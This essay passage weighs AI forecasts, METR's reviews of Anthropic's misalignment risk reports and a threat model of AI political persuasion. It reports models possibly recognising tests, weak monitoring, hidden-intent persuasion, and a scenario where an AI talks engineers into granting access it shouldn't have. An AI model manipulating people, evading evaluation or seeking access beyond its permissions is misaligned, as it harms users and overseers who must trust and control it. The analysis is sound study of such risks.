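Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who reviewed the use of AI in the 2024 elections, take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. After each technical advance, companies still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, and customers have to learn to trust the results. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models are improving fast but doubt that the economy can absorb the improvements at the same speed.

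Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is in some doubt, because Claude had three times the effect of professional canvassers on how much of a cash bonus people gave to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to a good cause isn't against the giver's interests.

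Sceptics often support claims about what AI can't do with an example of a model failing at something easy. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of them describes playing rock-paper-scissors with each new chatbot. The chatbot goes first, loses every time, and can't work out that its opponent wins by waiting to see its choice. The failure is real, but such examples date quickly. According to a note in the published conversation, a newer image-generation technique had already fixed another of the failures discussed.

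### Scoring the forecasts

Comparing people's dated predictions with the results is a better test of their judgement about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* remarks that every other paper on AI begins by calling progress fast, but few specify how fast it was or whether anyone predicted it.

Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. One of his measures is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

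| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
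| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

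Taking up to three times as long as promised would ruin many business plans, but the gap between Alexander Nix's claims and his firm's actual work was much larger. Someone who believed AI executives' forecasts and added a year to their dates would have predicted progress more accurately than someone who ignored the forecasts because the executives had shares to sell.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by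 the end of 2027 at only 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

FrontierMath results show the same pattern, but OpenAI paid for the test's creation and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. A high score by one of its models could therefore in principle reflect preparation for that test. The results on open problems are stronger evidence that AI can do new mathematics, because no one had solutions that could have leaked. They also make the FrontierMath scores much easier to believe.

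Todd has a stake in this too. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AI might match human abilities by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for executives' hype. By his own scoring, he was, if anything, too cautious. But the numbers are easy to check, and he reports a forecast that may prove too high, of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

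One 18-month period also does not establish that forecasters always expect too little progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". Todd attributes the recent errors to faster progress after 2024, which many people, including him, expected to slow down again.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. So Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim has held up so far, though it concerns decades and two years is too short to confirm it. On AI's abilities, the results have gone against the sceptics. A model that solves open problems in mathematics is doing more than producing plausible text, whether or not that counts as understanding.

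### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims

Developers also claim that their systems are safe, and they profit when people believe them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the danger from its models as of 15 July. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons these conclusions could be wrong, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company thinks.

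The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". The article considers it more serious that, for eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself, which makes its report more credible as a record of events. The lapse also shows that a safeguard in a company's policies can be switched off in practice.

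Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's misalignment argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

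If an AI system is safe only because it lacks an ability, that safety ends when it gains the ability, and most forecasters have expected such abilities to arrive later than they did. A reader who is reassured by "low risk" is relying on much the same claim as a sceptic who says that AI isn't very capable.

The claim is also hard to test. In its June evaluation of Mythos 5, one of the main models in the report, METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It relied instead on trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

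Like James Vicary facing regulators, an AI company may have reason to understate a figure when a higher one would trigger its own safety rules. Anthropic's public report, for example, said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

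In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR had far more access for this review than for the one in October, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

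*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with such ties could not legally audit a company's books. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared.

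These are good reasons to want a checker with legal powers. METR's findings still have some value, because METR sometimes disagrees with the company, which makes its agreement more credible than that of a reviewer who has never objected. For example, Anthropic argued in its February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* replied that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

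## Building a threat model from measured quantities

The warning "AI can manipulate people" leaves out who would do it, to whom and with what effect, so no result could count against it. A threat model is an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. For persuasion, it has to cover who acts, how many people they reach, how many of those people engage, how far their views move, how long the change lasts and what the attempt costs. Researchers have measured most of these quantities, but seldom in the same study.

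### From a warning to a calculation

Chen and colleagues start from the idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Adding the time a change lasts gives a simple formula:

lasting changes = people contacted × share who engage × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts.

Dividing the total spending by the result gives the cost of each lasting change.

The quantities multiply, so doubling the share of people who engage achieves as much as doubling the effect on each person. The share who engage also has more room to grow. If a conversation already changes 21 answers in 100, a better chatbot can raise that number less than fivefold, but a reply rate of 1.7% could in principle rise almost sixtyfold.

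### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues based their prices on a survey experiment about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which 5 remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher was equally persuasive.

The researchers then paid to find people who would talk to a chatbot. The last column shows the cost of a conversation divided by 5%, the share of people whose answers would still differ weeks later.

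| Where the people came from | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| A website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

For ordinary campaigning, Chen and colleagues assumed YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, at $50 per thousand showings. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which meant an ad would persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

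That choice determines the result of the comparison, because at 14%, ordinary ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than the chatbot. The researchers preferred the lowest answer because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion and because real campaigns often have very little effect. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments support the second reason, though they included very little evidence on video ads.

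The chatbot's estimated price is probably too low, because it assumes that the effect would be as large in real life as in the survey. Someone who types replies is at least paying attention, so a conversation should lose less of its effect than an ad does. But the researchers found that people from the survey website engaged more readily than people who came through Meta. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that the AI may have seemed more neutral because participants knew they were in a scientific study. If the effect were half as large, the chatbot would cost $96 to $148 per person and lose most or all of its price advantage. These figures are also for changing opinions about one policy, and votes for a candidate are usually harder to change.

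Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary campaigning is much easier to scale. The survey website had only about 110,000 active American users, of whom roughly 5,500 would be persuaded. But their estimates for Meta and YouTube are closer to each other than that conclusion suggests. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 people, or 440 per million. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, or 500 per million.

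The prices also go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues tested newer models on the same policy in August 2025, and support rose by 20.3 points. If this larger effect faded at the same rate and recruitment cost the same, the price per person would fall to between $31 and $47.

### A worked case

Suppose a campaign has an AI chatbot text a million people about a policy. If 1.7% reply, as one campaign reported in 2026, the chatbot will have 17,000 conversations. If these have the same 21-percentage-point effect as the overt conversation in the eight-week experiment by Kalla and two colleagues, 3,570 people will change their answer about the policy.

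Suppose that a company with a million users has its assistant argue for the same policy whenever the subject comes up. If this moves users by 1 point, as stealth persuasion did in the same experiment, 10,000 people will change their answer.

Both figures assume that nobody already agrees, that opponents don't respond and that the effect lasts. The campaign's figure also assumes that every reply leads to a full conversation and that people who reply are as easy to persuade as paid participants. The company's figure also assumes that users raise the policy as often as the participants did, keep using the assistant for eight weeks and don't find out. The table changes one assumption at a time.

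| Actor | Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Share who reply | 1.7% | 10% | 21,000 |
| Campaign | Repliers who have a full conversation | All | 10–20% | 357–714 |
| Campaign | Effect on each person | 21 points | 42 points | 7,140 |
| Campaign | Effect on each person | 21 points | 2 points | 340 |
| Campaign | Repliers who already agree | None | Half | 1,785 |
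| Campaign | Share of the effect that lasts | All | 38% | 1,357 |
| Company | Effect on each user | 1 point | 0 to 6 points | 0–60,000 |
| Company | Users who already agree | None | Half | 5,000 |
| Company | Share of the effect that lasts | All | 38% | 3,800 |
| Company | Number of users | 1 million | 121 million | 1,210,000 |

The 10% reply rate is the most optimistic figure from a company that sells AI texting. The 10–20% is the share of repliers who stayed for an hour or more in the campaign that reported 1.7%. It is pessimistic because a ten-minute conversation can also change someone's mind. The 2 points reflect how little people shifted on Harris and Trump. The 38% is the share of the effect that remained after five weeks in Chen and colleagues' survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share after a month. Nobody has measured how fast the effect of stealth persuasion fades.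 The 0 to 6 point range comes from the rough confidence interval for the eight-week experiment. The 121 million is an estimate of the combined daily users of six leading chatbots worldwide in March 2025.

Several assumptions could fail at once. At an invented price of 3 cents per text, the campaign would spend $30,000, or $8.40 for each of its 3,570 changed answers. If only 10–20% of repliers had a full conversation and 38% of the effect lasted, the campaign would have 136 to 271 changed answers a month later, at $221 to $111 each.

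### Skill in argument and control of an assistant

The company needs very little persuasive skill to change 10,000 answers because it already has the users. To match that total, the campaign's chatbot would have to move each of its 17,000 repliers by 59 points, nearly three times the effect of the overt conversation. If only a fifth of the repliers stayed to talk, the chatbot would fall short of 10,000 even if it convinced everyone who stayed.

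The campaign would beat the company if its reply rate were 10%, or if stealth persuasion had no effect, which is possible. Almost any campaign can buy a million phone numbers, while few organisations control an assistant with a million users. A threat model therefore also needs an estimate of how likely each actor is to try. The company would risk its customers' trust if anyone found out, but an employee, a government or an intruder who changed the assistant's instructions might not care. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper warns of malicious actors who gain control of systems that people rely on for political advice.

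A shopping experiment gives some evidence of how much a chatbot's instructions matter. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. When the chatbot promoted them openly, with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% of participants chose one. When the researchers told it to hide its intent, 40.7% did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. People should be harder to sway on politics, since few have firm views about products. But a result of 1 point on one economic policy does not show the most that an assistant's owner could do on other subjects.

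### Threats that a small average doesn't rule out

An average across thousands of people is useful for judging threats to elections, where an actor needs many votes. For other threats, the actor needs to persuade only one person. Tadepalli mentions a scenario in which an AI that can't yet act in the world convinces people to act on its behalf. Suppose 20 engineers work with a model every day, and each has a 5% chance of eventually giving it access it shouldn't have. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them gives it access is 64%. A study of strangers' views on economic policy is almost no help in estimating a probability like that 5%.

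To estimate it, researchers would need to observe people who work with a model for months. A company could give a model a hidden aim, such as getting more computer access, and have volunteers work with it in a mock office. It could then compare how often the volunteers approved the model's requests with how often a control group approved an ordinary model's, and check whether the gap grew as the volunteers came to trust the model. Records of who approved real requests to loosen security would also help, though they couldn't show why someone agreed.

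Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, so their results don't cover users who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot. They predict, but did not test, that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships, one-sided bonds like those that fans form with celebrities.

An ordinary experiment could easily miss serious harm to such users. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, an experiment with about 1,050 users would include one victim on average, with a 35% chance of including none. Among 121 million daily users, there would be 121,000 victims. To detect such harm, researchers would need to recruit people who already rely heavily on companion chatbots, follow them for a year or more, and count severe outcomes, such as giving away savings or stopping medication, instead of averaging everyone's answers. Randomly giving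 some of them a version with limits on use would show how much of the harm came from the chatbot. Reports from doctors could reveal cases sooner, but not how many would have happened without the chatbot.

An AI could also influence people without conversing with them. Tadepalli notes that an AI in charge of a platform could manipulate its recommendations, and Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media might be cheaper than running chatbots. Each method would need its own calculation, because the reply rate for text messages doesn't apply to either.

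### How institutions treat persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped persuasion and kept three tracked categories. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

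There is a reasonable argument for the change. Political persuasion usually works slowly, opponents can answer it, and the people running an operation often matter more than the model. OpenAI's measurements had also been poor. According to Chen and colleagues, the company rated its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk based mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be, rather than on whether the messages changed their minds. But a poor measurement is a reason to improve the test, and rules against campaigning don't help the company notice when a new model becomes much more persuasive.

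Persuasion has since reappeared in another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. By May 2026, its risk tiers included harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI probably added manipulation because the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same four risks.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the abilities for which it sets a "critical capability level", a point at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold exploratory.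 The company's tests measure both how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The second measure is relevant to Sam Altman's worry about accidental persuasion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version kept the threshold and classed manipulation as a misuse risk.

A capability threshold can identify a more persuasive model before anyone uses it in a campaign, but it doesn't measure how many people the model reaches. Treating manipulation as misuse also focuses attention on customers and intruders. It doesn't obviously cover a company slanting its own assistant, the scenario that produced the larger number in the worked case.

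The EU regulates conduct regardless of what the model can do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) summarises the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires political ads to carry a label and name their sponsor, and requires that people be able to learn the main criteria behind any targeting that uses personal data. The reason for these rules is that voters should know who is trying to influence them and why they were chosen, and this reason holds even if the gain from targeting is small. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell users when they are talking to an AI.

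Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a notice that a chatbot is an AI makes it less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone already knew it was an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and the order to conceal it, the effect fell to 6.3 points. This is good evidence for making campaigns disclose their purpose, though a dishonest operator could lie about it, and people may stop noticing a message they see every day.

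### Working rules

Anyone using figures like these should record where each one came from and what its source stood to gain. In the worked case, the 1.7% reply rate came from a campaign, and the 5–10% rate came from a company selling the service. Bayes' rule is a reason to give the seller's figure less weight, but not to ignore it.

Laboratory and field figures need separate labels, because multiplying them together hides an assumption. The figure of 3,570 changed answers combines a reply rate from a real campaign with an effect on paid participants, which assumes that voters who reply would be persuaded to the same degree. A campaign could measure the effect on those voters directly in a fairly small trial by waiting until they reply, then randomly giving them either a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. If the true effect were 21 points, about 90 people in each group would give an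 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 5 points would require about 1,600 in each group. Testing the whole list instead would require about 310,000 in each group, because the difference to detect would be only 0.36 points.

Every number also needs a date and, for AI, the name of the model. In early 2025 Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign ads, but by August newer models were clearly more persuasive. Quoting the first result in 2026 without its date would mislead readers.

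For the same reason, a test of today's model is best treated as a lower bound on what later models will be able to do. It isn't a lower bound on their effect in ordinary life, because paid participants are more attentive than voters. The 21-point result may therefore understate what the best chatbot of 2028 could do, yet still overstate the effect of a text from that chatbot on a voter.

Finally, people should write down in advance which results would change their estimate, so that unwelcome results are harder to dismiss. In the worked case, the campaign's figure should rise if reply rates pass 10%, and fall if an experiment among repliers finds an effect of only a few points. The company's figure should rise if a larger stealth experiment finds an effect above 3 points, or if a chatbot that raises the subject itself does much better than one that waits.

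### Precaution and false alarms

Waiting for precise figures can be a mistake when a harm is severe and hard to reverse. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the damage from an event that would otherwise cost $100 million. The safeguard is worth buying if the event has more than a 2% chance of happening each year, so someone can justify it without exaggerating that chance, even if they think the event probably won't happen.

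False alarms do harm too, because they use up money and attention, make later warnings less credible and advertise the product. Warnings about manipulated elections can also lead voters to distrust honest results. Restrictions may also prevent the good uses that Simon mentions, such as helping people quit smoking. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties against the campaign behind it. That reaction could discourage honest campaigns from being open.

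Some precautions take so little effort that they are justified now. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning that chatbots may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%) without a detectable fall in general trust in AI. A general warning worked about as well as one that disclosed which side the chatbot would take, so the precaution doesn't depend on operators being honest about their chatbot's aims. But participants read the warning just before the conversation, and nobody knows whether it would still work weeks later.

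Outside audits of widely used assistants' instructions and answers would also be worthwhile, since a small slant could reach many people. A ban on political chatbots would need stronger evidence to justify it. It would stop campaigns from both answering voters' questions and persuading them, and at current reply rates it would prevent few changes of mind.
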